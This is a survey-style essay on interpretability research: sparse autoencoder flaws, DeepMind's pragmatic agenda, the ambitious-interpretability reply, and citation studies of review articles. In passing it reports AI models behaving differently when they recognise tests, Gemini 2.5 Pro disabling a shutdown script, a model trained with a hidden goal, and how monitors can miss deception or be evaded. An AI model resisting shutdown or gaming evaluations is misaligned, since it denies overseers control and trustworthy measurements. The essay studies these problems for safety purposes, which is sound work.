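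The experiments are stronger evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete than that the features in large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. It is also an SAE whose size someone chose, so there is no better reason to treat its parts as basic. And a direction can be written as a sum even if the model doesn't compute with the terms of that sum. Leask and colleagues studied two fairly small models and no very large SAEs, and they say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. They were disputing the belief that SAEs find such units, and Olah and colleagues' claim that networks have them could be true even if SAEs fail to find them.

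Transcoders have a similar fault. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. The graphs that Lindsey and colleagues describe did not show this, and instead showed features resembling entries in a lookup table, each for particular combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because training rewards preserving information but not shape.

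### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting, like compounds, is a consequence of dictionary size. A broad feature in a small SAE may become several narrow ones in a larger SAE. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for a capital "L", where one might expect a single feature for the letter. They consider this fairly harmless, since a person can find both features and use them together.

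The researchers worry more about absorption, in which a feature appears to track a concept but fails to fire on some examples because a narrower feature fires instead. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, one feature fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. Switching off the "short" feature reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other feature. When the researchers removed the component for the letter S from the "short" feature and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared, showing that the narrower feature had been carrying the information about the letter.

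This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let "starts with S" and "short" be perpendicular directions of length 1, and let both have strength 1 on the word "short". If the SAE uses a feature for each, the penalty is 2λ. If it instead learns one feature that points halfway between them, gives it a strength of √2, and keeps the general S feature off, it rebuilds the activations equally well with a penalty of about 1.41λ. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, states more generally that absorption lowers the penalty whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S".

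Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one could occur only together with another. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger or sparser SAEs.

Absorption is a serious fault in a monitor. A feature labelled "deception" could pass every spot check and still fail to activate on one kind of deception that has its own feature, and an engineer could not tell this from the label.

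Zhang and Wang describe a related fault, which they call sharding. In an SAE for the model Pythia-160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The two features almost never fired together, yet they wrote similar directions into the model. Adding either direction to prompts where both features were off made the same next word more likely by nearly the same amount. An engineer who switched off one feature would therefore leave most of its effect available through the other.

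Zhang and Wang also examined more than 600 SAEs and found that the features responsible for the most activation were slightly harder to explain than the rest. Their three-passage test gave perfect orderings 61.8% of the time for the top quarter and 64.1% for the others. Two of the seven types of SAE did not show this gap clearly. But these features weigh most in an attribution graph, so ideally they would be the easiest to explain.

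### The same model with a different seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If features are natural units, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. In Pythia-160M, only 42% of the features in one SAE had a close match in the other. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features. Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

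Many of the unmatched features had sensible meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. An auditor who read a single SAE would miss such features if they appeared only in an SAE trained from another seed.

Leask and colleagues had reported much better agreement, with 94% of features matching between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size. Much of the difference probably comes from the type and size of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with the older sparsity penalty than with TopK, and agreement fell as dictionaries grew.

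Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what happens to the features that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. The results for several types of SAE were:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
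|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK (main setting) | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type in the table also reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of features in the main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

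The unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, and their labels more often described punctuation or fragments of words. To allow for their rarity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

They also found that unstable features from different seeds occupied largely the same subspace. To show how this can happen, they made an artificial example with 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. A typical learned feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane and runs with different seeds learned different sets.

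Hu and colleagues had this result in mind when they suggested that researchers might move from features to subspaces. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) already describes an SAE whose units are subspaces. Still, the reproducible region in GPT-2 had an effective size of about 60% of all the dimensions, far too broad for an engineer to remove or monitor as a unit. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable feature arises the way their artificial ones did.

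The same experiments give the natural-unit view some support. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stability disappeared, although automatic labels could still score well. The stable features therefore reflect something GPT-2 learned, even if they don't form a complete list.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs may be useful even if their features aren't canonical, and Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". This reply is convincing for steering, because an engineer can test whether a direction works without knowing whether it is basic. It is much less convincing for the audit that Elhage and colleagues hoped for. An auditor who finds no feature for deception can't tell whether the model lacks one or whether one would have appeared with a larger dictionary or another seed.

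If no decomposition is uniquely right, choosing a dictionary size also means choosing a unit. In the example with colours and shapes, an engineer who wants to remove "blue" must switch off one feature in the small SAE but three in the large one, where each blue feature also represents a shape. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. Their tests support this. The best size for classifying text with a single SAE feature varied across eight datasets. When they switched off the features for one concept and checked whether other concepts were unaffected, larger dictionaries tended to do worse.

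Some of the view's leading supporters have also moved away from a single natural unit. In 2020 Olah and colleagues compared features to cells and hoped for a science built around features. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, one of whom co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, still draw on biology but now expect "a patchwork of conceptual models and tools operating at different levels". They point out that molecular biologists and ecologists use different models because they want to predict and change different things.

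## The view that goals should come before units

If researchers end up with a patchwork of tools, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath expect, they will need a way to choose among them. Some propose first deciding what to achieve, such as catching a model that lies, then finding a way to measure progress, and only then picking a unit of analysis, if they need one.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had adopted this approach. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they have stopped aiming to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. They now choose problems that they think matter for the safety of artificial general intelligence and judge methods by results, an approach they call "pragmatic" interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a philosophical argument for a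 similar position, that an explanation is a useful model for predicting and controlling a network and there need not be one true explanation to discover.

### Why DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority

The change began with SAEs, which the team had worked on for much of 2024. The team had measured progress by how accurately an SAE of a given sparsity reconstructed a model's activations. A perfect score would have been impressive, but nobody knew how useful a slightly better score was.

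Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for a task they could describe without mentioning interpretability. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, they chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). They trained detectors on the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B for about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some of these prompts only looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. The researchers expected a detector built from a few SAE features to do well on the new prompts because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

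An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features together could fit it, but they did clearly worse than the probe on new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than probes trained on the originals, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

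Smith and colleagues don't know why the SAE did worse. It may have missed a concept that the model represents. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe found a useful mixture of several concepts and the SAE worked as intended. The difference matters to anyone who wants to know the model's natural units, but an engineer who needs a monitor would use the probe either way.

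One result alone wouldn't have changed the team's priorities, but other groups had also reported disappointing results, including Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They didn't conclude that SAEs were useless. Their own SAE had revealed that harmful and harmless prompts in the training data differed in formatting, such as closing brackets, although Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can catch such flaws too. The team still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody thought to look for. Three weeks after the December statement, DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, the successor to its public collection of SAEs.

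In this rare case, researchers have explained in detail why they moved away from a unit. They cite poor experimental results and the availability of more capable models to study, not a new way of classifying the field. That fits the explanation that experiments drive the choice of unit and surveys record it.

### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The DeepMind team starts a project with what it calls a North Star, a goal that would make future AI safer if achieved. One example is stopping models from behaving differently when they know someone is testing them. Future models aren't available to study, so the team picks a proxy task, a measurable problem in a current model. Team members consider a proxy good if success on it would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

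Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated, and the model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best version of that direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although the field had hoped they would supply cleaner directions for such concepts.

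Nanda, Engels and colleagues conclude that researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develop something complicated only when these fail. They followed this advice when investigating why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning showed confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They didn't have to choose a unit of analysis because they didn't look inside the model.

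In another project, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did need a unit, but chose it late. They wanted to control what a model learns from flawed data, so they tried to train a model on examples that all contained a misleading cue, without changing the data or letting the model learn the cue. They first tried blocking the parts of each training update that lay along unwanted concept directions, which didn't work. After several more attempts, they succeeded by removing whole subspaces from the activations during training. Someone committed to single directions from the start might have stopped earlier.

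The team has since looked for causes in the training data. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and not to later stages such as reinforcement learning. Deleting the bad examples, an obvious repair, often works surprisingly poorly, as Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* Even this repair has a unit of analysis, which is the training example rather than a part of the model.

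Some academics want similar standards for the whole field. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research by whether its findings change people's decisions in ways that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model. Under their checklist, researchers start with a specific problem and an audience, and later carry out the proposed action themselves and compare it with standard methods such as prompting.

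### Surveys organised by task or goal

Surveys can follow the same order, so that the reader chooses a problem first and a unit later. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) offers a "task-centric" taxonomy as a roadmap for beginners. It contrasts this taxonomy with three earlier surveys, including Ferrando and colleagues', which it describes as centred on techniques.

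The tasks in the roadmap are research questions about units. Its three main branches are the study of features, circuits and universality, which Rai and colleagues take explicitly from Olah and colleagues' 2020 essay. A beginner with a concept in mind follows the "targeted" workflow for studying features, which the survey illustrates with probing, and a beginner without one follows the "open-ended" workflow, illustrated with SAEs. The roadmap is more practical than a list of techniques because it gives the steps of a project, but a beginner who follows it accepts features and circuits as the things to study before choosing a task.

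Barez and colleagues come closer to starting from goals. They divide the field into six orientations, meaning research programmes with their own goals, assumptions and trade-offs, and treat methods as tools that several orientations can share. Their decision framework then matches each orientation to a reader's priorities:

| Orientation | Suits someone who wants to | What a newcomer would work on | Time to impact | Robustness to deception by the model |
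|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer soon | Steering, probes and behavioural tests on proxy tasks | Short | Medium |
| Ambitious | Guarantee in the long term that harmful behaviour is absent | Finding circuits and testing them ever more strictly | Long | High |
| Developmental | Explain how capabilities form | Mathematical signs of distinct stages in training | Long | Unknown |
| Across time | Train and deploy language models safely | Forecasting behaviour during training and changing the training | Medium | Unknown |
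| Introspective | Give ordinary users explanations | Training models to explain themselves and checking what they report | Medium | Low |
| Automated | Analyse more than people could by hand | AI agents that find and label features or circuits | Short | Low |

The last two columns are Barez and colleagues' judgements, not measurements. Their "high" for ambitious interpretability seems to describe what the programme would achieve if it succeeded, since they note that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings. They also say that the orientations can be combined.

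None of the six orientations is defined by a unit, but they begin about 100 pages into the survey, after long chapters on extracting features and discovering circuits. A reader who starts at the beginning will already be familiar with those units when she reaches the advice on choosing a goal.

Suppose the engineer who wants to remove flattery is new to the field and consults each survey. If she followed Mueller and colleagues, she would search the layers and submodules and edit the ones responsible. With a survey sorted only by unit, she would have to choose among neurons, heads and directions herself. With Rai and colleagues' roadmap, she would probably train a probe to find a flattery feature. Under Barez and colleagues' framework, she would take the pragmatic orientation, which includes prompting as a baseline, so she might discover that an instruction not to flatter is enough. If she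 also controlled training, she might choose their "across time" orientation and ask why the model learned to flatter. Her first experiment would therefore depend on which survey she used, but this doesn't show that real newcomers follow the surveys.

Goals can also become survey categories quickly. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts research by agenda and by how each agenda is supposed to help, has an entry for pragmatic interpretability and estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on it. The entry lists DeepMind's statement among the agenda's outputs. Here the survey recorded a change that a research group had already made and announced, but later readers may still use the category to decide what to work on.

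### When a proxy task is too narrow

A badly chosen proxy can mislead researchers as much as a badly chosen unit. In the two-neuron model, neuron 1 equals (A + B)/√2, where A is flattery and B is formality. Suppose that in the test set, every flattering reply has A = 2 and B = 2, and every other reply has A = 0 and B = 0. Neuron 1 is then 2.83 for flattering replies and 0 for the rest, so a monitor that reads only this neuron gets a perfect score. But it would miss a casual flattering reply with A = 2 and B = −2, because neuron 1 would be 0. A monitor that reads the direction for A would catch both kinds of flattery, but it would also get a perfect score on the test, so the engineer couldn't tell from the test that it was better.

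*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that success on a proxy justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal mechanisms that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Researchers therefore can't avoid questions about a model's structure just by measuring performance.

The DeepMind team accepts much of this. It warns that a lie detector could score perfectly by catching only models that openly write that they should lie, and it advises researchers to keep looking for ways that success on the proxy could fail to achieve the goal. Its own examples have this problem. The direction subtracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts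 this happened but considers it important to check.

The team also praises an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged other researchers to find it. The researchers received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Such a search might not find a goal that arose without anyone planting it.

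A list of goals can also leave things out. When the available proxies are very poor, the DeepMind team usually recommends waiting for better models. Its example is detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words. The team considers this problem extremely important but hard to study productively, because nobody knows what such models will look like. Waiting may be a sensible use of time, but if most researchers did it, the field would neglect problems that lack a good test, just as it might neglect a unit that no survey listed.

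### Curiosity and basic research

Critics also worry that short-term tests will drive out basic research. One commenter on the DeepMind statement asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before developing them, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years.

There are also examples from AI. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts of Stanford notes that the discovery of induction heads, pairs of attention heads that continue repeated text, led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. Orgad and colleagues, who want more practical research, cite a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues that feedforward blocks store information much as a lookup table does. Geva and colleagues recommended no specific action, but others later used the idea to design methods for editing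 facts in models. If every project had been required to show a practical benefit, this work would have looked like a failure at the time.

The DeepMind team's rule is less strict. It allows curiosity-driven projects if researchers choose a promising setting, limit the time (the team aims for two weeks), and then test what they have found. The test can be a simple prediction about what an intervention will do. The team thinks such work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, but also that interpretability already has too much of it, because it is what most researchers enjoy. Its members disagree about the right balance.

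The team's favourite example partly supports the critics. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when someone at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful before then. In another of his group's projects, led by Christina Lu, researchers spent a month or two exploring what the model's "Assistant" character was before they found a direction associated with it and a practical use to test. Nanda, Engels and colleagues concede that the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task. They attribute the group's success partly to its access to new, little-studied models, which most researchers lack.

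### The ambitious programme's reply

Four days after the DeepMind statement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the goal that the DeepMind team had given up, which is to understand fully how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he wrote that reports of the programme's death "have been greatly exaggerated". Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had expressed a similar hope for a kind of MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

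Gao gives two reasons for wanting to understand why a method works. First, behaviour may not distinguish between rival explanations, for example when a model might be scheming. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a bug by making a program print messages, where each attempt yields a little information, and understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future AI will probably differ greatly from current models. He writes that someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works has "no idea when it might suddenly stop working".

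He also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations of its features, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much the model's performance drops. No existing technique scores above zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker tests for now and can make them stricter as techniques improve.

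As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with a circuit that researchers described in 2022, which identifies the person in a sentence who receives something. That circuit included more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the feedforward blocks. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models with sparse connections instead of explaining existing ones. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models. Gao replies that researchers would learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2 from an interpretable version of GPT-1, an early OpenAI model.

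The two programmes disagree mainly about how complete an explanation must be, rather than about which unit is right. Gao wants any unit to support a complete explanation, whereas the DeepMind team is satisfied with a partial one that works. His own circuits consist of neurons and attention channels, which become usable units once training has made the model sparse, but he is also enthusiastic about Anthropic's feature graphs and about approaches that don't use circuits.

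One commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the complete version is possible, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in it that might change the answer. If a good but imperfect argument is enough, the commenter can't see how the ambitious programme still differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter defends Gao, arguing that optimising a model against a monitor encourages the model to hide what the monitor detects. Deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and it could help engineers correct the cause of the problem.

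### Common ground with Mueller and colleagues

Mueller and colleagues also say that the best unit depends on the goal. Like DeepMind, they recommend SAEs mainly to people who don't yet know what they are looking for. If someone already has a definite concept in mind, both groups prefer methods that use examples chosen to isolate it. Mueller and colleagues say engineers should judge an edit mainly by how well the corrected model performs, which is close to judging it on a proxy task.

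Mueller and colleagues consider only which part of the model suits the goal, while the DeepMind team also considers prompts, written reasoning and training data. A better list of mediators would not have helped the DeepMind team solve the shutdown problem any faster. Mueller and colleagues judge units by sparsity and faithfulness, which describe how well a unit explains a model. DeepMind asks researchers to show a benefit they can describe without interpretability terms.

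The disagreement most affects the development of new units. Models represent the days of the week on a circle, and Mueller and colleagues cite this as a reason to look for features with more than one dimension. Under DeepMind's rule, a researcher would look for such features only after single directions had failed on an important task.

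## Whether review articles redirect research or only record it

How a survey sorts interpretability matters only if surveys affect what researchers do next. The field is too young to offer much evidence, but sociologists have studied review articles across science. In *Creative Destruction*, McMahan and McFarland (2021) followed millions of papers to see whether they gained or lost citations after a review discussed them, and whether the structure of the surrounding research changed.

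### Citations after a review

McMahan and McFarland counted only articles in the Annual Reviews journals as reviews. These journals invite established experts to summarise a field. They then collected every article published from 1990 to 2016 in the journals those reviews cited most, a total of 5.9 million articles in 1,155 journals. Annual Reviews articles had cited about 9% of these articles. Reviews in other journals count as ordinary articles under this definition, which should make any effect look smaller than it is.

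Comparing citations before and after a review would be misleading, because citations rise and fall anyway, typically peaking about five years after publication. The researchers therefore fitted a separate curve to each paper and looked for a break in it after a review:

log(expected citations in a year) = the paper's usual rise and fall + b × log₂(1 + number of reviews so far) + controls

The controls include the journal's impact, the subject, and a score for how often other authors cite the paper alongside papers that reviews have covered. This score helps separate the effect of a review from the kind of paper reviewers tend to choose. The researchers excluded citations from the reviews themselves.

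McMahan and McFarland estimated b at −0.119. After one review, log₂(1 + 1) is 1, so expected citations in every later year are multiplied by e^−0.119, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. After three reviews, the logarithm is 2 and the fall is 21%. Their paper gives about 30% for three reviews, which comes from applying the 11% fall three times and doesn't match their formula.

Among papers that at least one review had cited, the median fall was much larger, at 38%. The 11% figure is for an average paper in the whole sample, before any adjustment for subject. The model lets the effect vary from paper to paper, and most papers in the sample were never cited in an Annual Reviews article, so they carry no information about the effect and can pull the estimate towards zero. When the researchers let the effect vary only between journals, b was about −0.40, a fall of a third. The 38% is therefore the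 better guide to what happens to a paper that a review cites.

The model predicts at least a small gain in citations for about 30% of reviewed papers, and predicts that about one in eight of these will more than double their citations.

However, an earlier study, *The kiss of death?* (Lachance, Poirier and Larivière, 2014), found no significant change in citations to biomedical papers from 1990 after reviews first cited them in 1992 or 1995. The study appears to have included reviews from any journal, so the authority of Annual Reviews may explain the disagreement.

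Results from a different measure fit that explanation. The disruption index is high when later papers cite a work but not its references, and low when they cite both. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports that 1.17 million ordinary reviews scored low on a measure of this kind, even compared with a random network, while articles in the prestigious *Reviews of Modern Physics* scored high. Ordinary reviews may still draw some citations away from their sources, since *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) finds that reviews consistently rank above the papers they cite.

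### How the surrounding research changes

A review could reduce citations to most of its sources without changing how researchers see the field. To look for such a change, McMahan and McFarland used co-citation, which links two papers whenever a third cites both. They mapped these links among each review's references for the seven years before the review appeared and again for the seven years after.

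They measured path length and clustering in each network and compared both with those of random networks of the same size. Path length is short when a few steps lead from any paper to any other. Clustering is high when papers form tight groups, so that if authors often cite A with B and A with C, they also cite B with C.

In a sample of about 607,000 co-citation networks, McMahan and McFarland found that clustering fell by 0.208 standard deviations more after an Annual Reviews article than after other articles, and path length fell by 0.145 more. For example, suppose that authors usually cite papers on neurons together and papers on directions together, and cite one paper comparing the two units with both groups. Clustering and path length would both fall if authors later cited the comparison paper with one paper from either group, and cited two neuron papers together less often.

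Review authors may choose fields that are already about to change in this way. To account for this, the researchers paired about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with articles elsewhere whose references had a similar network, age and number of citations. The extra fall in clustering shrank to 0.070, about a third of the earlier figure, while the extra fall in path length shrank only to 0.109. Much of the loosening would probably have happened without an Annual Reviews article.

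However, the matched articles included many reviews from other journals. The comparison therefore mainly measures what an Annual Reviews article adds to an ordinary review, and the effect of having any review at all could be larger.

The pattern hardly changed when the researchers ignored every later paper that cited the review. They conclude that reviews influence people who don't cite them. But the same result would appear if the field had been changing for some other reason and the review happened to come out during that change. Matching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the researchers could match only on properties they had measured.

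They also asked which papers became more central. Papers gained more from reviews if they were already well connected and also linked separate groups. A paper in the top 5% on both measures rose in centrality by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. In one of their examples, papers on geography and evolution began to refer to new genetic work after a 1996 review of insect populations. Reviewers often cited their own papers, but those papers got no clear extra boost.

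Reviews therefore seem to both record and redirect research. They tend to appear when separate groups of researchers are beginning to connect, and then strengthen the connection and influence which papers represent it. That would count as influence under Lewis's looser test, which includes changes in how or when something happens, though the effects in matched comparisons are small.

### Large fields settle on a canon

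A survey can redirect researchers' attention only if that attention can still shift. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that it shifts less as fields grow, because overloaded readers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, and because new ideas arrive too fast for any one to gain a following. They tested six predictions from this theory on 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, and all six held.

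The clearest result is that the ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers changes less from year to year when the subject is larger. The correlation between one year's ranking and the next is only 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 new papers a year, but 0.74 in one with 100,000. New papers can still become some of the most cited in a very large field, but they typically do so within a year or not at all. In a small field, the median time for a paper to reach the top 0.1% is nine years.

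Size may not be the whole cause, because large fields also tend to be older. Chu and Evans say they can't directly rule out age as an explanation. In their supplementary analysis, which controls for the year and for differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would add 0.18, well short of the 0.49 difference between the two figures above.

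Other parts of the study are less secure. Chu and Evans show that citations are more unequal in larger fields, but Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020) had already warned in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations* that most apparent differences between fields in such measures are artefacts of changing totals. Two of the six predictions also rely on the disruption index, and Petersen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that changing citation habits distort it.

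The dispute over the index has since widened. In August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues of a well-known claim that science has become less disruptive. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst's team blames most of the decline on database errors, especially old papers that wrongly appear to have no references. The original researchers reply that a meaningful decline remains after these errors are corrected. Three of them also co-wrote *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an inventory of 105 studies, most of which report a decline.

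The finding about stable rankings doesn't depend on the index. Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024), in *The Gerontocratization of Science*, used a different database and also found that lists of the 50 most-cited papers have become more stable. They also simulated a literature in which authors find papers partly at random and partly through citations. Exponential growth alone was enough to make old papers dominate. Attention can therefore settle on a few papers without any reviews, which is another reason not to credit a survey with every change that follows it.

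Research can also keep changing while its canon stays the same. Chu and Evans note that the most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a way of measuring protein, dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, although the field has kept changing. Physics Today's *It's all too much* (2021) considers whether the canon might consist mostly of such methods papers, and rejects the idea for physics. An interpretability paper might likewise stay at the top because everyone uses its technique, whatever unit of analysis they apply it to.

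### How far the findings apply to interpretability

In McMahan and McFarland's study, Annual Reviews articles tend to cover young fields made up of several active groups with few links between them. That is also a fair description of interpretability, with its groups working on neurons, circuits and sparse autoencoders.

Much of interpretability research appears in conference proceedings, preprints and blog posts, which McMahan and McFarland's data on journal articles don't include. Preprints also make any effect harder to date. If Mueller and colleagues' survey had affected citations between its first posting in 2024 and its journal publication in 2026, a model with a break in 2026 would treat that effect as part of the normal citation curve. Using 2024 instead would still be a problem, because the seven-year window before it begins in 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, and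 the window after it runs to 2031.

How much a review redirects research may depend on its authority. A researcher who wants an overview of interpretability can choose among surveys sorted by unit, technique, task or goal, and no publisher has singled out one as the official account. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, examined almost 17 million papers from across science and found that reviews are becoming more common in most fields, while their citation advantage is shrinking. They think the two trends are probably linked. They also found stronger signs of AI-generated text in reviews than in other papers, so the number of reviews will probably keep growing. Findings about ordinary reviews, which suggest a weak effect or none, may therefore be a better guide to interpretability than findings about Annual Reviews.

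It is also unclear which field's size matters. Interpretability is small, but it belongs to artificial intelligence, one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data. They studied only broad subjects and acknowledge that progress may happen at lower levels.

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers and found that the concentration of attention across topics stayed about the same for decades until 2017, then rose sharply. Each breakthrough also brought a burst of new ideas that later faded, and these cycles have been getting shorter. Google DeepMind's interpretability team went through a similar cycle with sparse autoencoders. A survey's categories could therefore go out of date before they influence much research.

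Chu and Evans's supplement also bears on whether newcomers keep the categories they first learn. A field's size when a scholar wrote a given paper had 16 to 30 times as much effect on how often she cited the most popular papers as its size when she entered the field. If researchers change their citation habits this readily, they may also abandon the categories they first learned, although a unit of analysis could be harder to change once someone has built tools for it.

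All these studies measure attention, which is only indirect evidence of which interventions people choose. An engineer might cite Olah and colleagues for the idea of a feature, then remove flattery from a model's answers by changing the prompt. Another might steer with a direction because a software library made it easy, and cite no survey. Citation data on interpretability itself would have the same limitation.

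### Selection and categories

A survey can influence readers through its selection (the papers it includes and emphasises) or its categories (the headings it sorts them under). Either can change without the other. Two surveys could discuss the same 200 papers, one under "neurons", "attention heads" and "directions" and the other under "editing", "steering" and "monitoring". Two others could use the same headings but share almost no papers.

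McMahan and McFarland compare articles that differ in both respects, as well as in prestige. A review could turn a few papers into hubs by praising them, whatever headings it uses. McMahan wrote in a later summary of the work that "not every review author would centre the same set of exemplary work", which is a point about selection. Chu and Evans don't study reviews. There is evidence that reviews redirect attention, but it doesn't yet show that a survey's unit of analysis does.

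An experiment could separate the effect of which papers a survey covers from the effect of how it groups them. Researchers would choose two sets of papers, one mostly about neurons and the other mostly about directions, and write one summary of each paper. They would then arrange each set once under headings by unit and once under headings by goal, making four short surveys. They would keep the summaries, length and any advice the same, but randomize the order of the sections because people may try whatever they read about first.

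Newcomers to interpretability would each receive one survey at random, along with a model that flatters its users and a few days to correct it. The researchers would record each person's first unit and first intervention, and whether she changed unit when the attempt failed. They would also provide equally convenient software for every unit, so that nobody chose neurons just because the code was ready. Suppose that these percentages of participants began with a direction (the numbers are invented):

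| Papers in the survey | Headings by unit | Headings by goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly about neurons | 40% | 30% |
| Mostly about directions | 60% | 50% |

The categories have an effect of 10 percentage points, measured by changing the headings while keeping the same papers. Selection has an effect of 20 points, which is the difference when the papers change but the headings don't. The table would also show if the headings mattered for only one set of papers.

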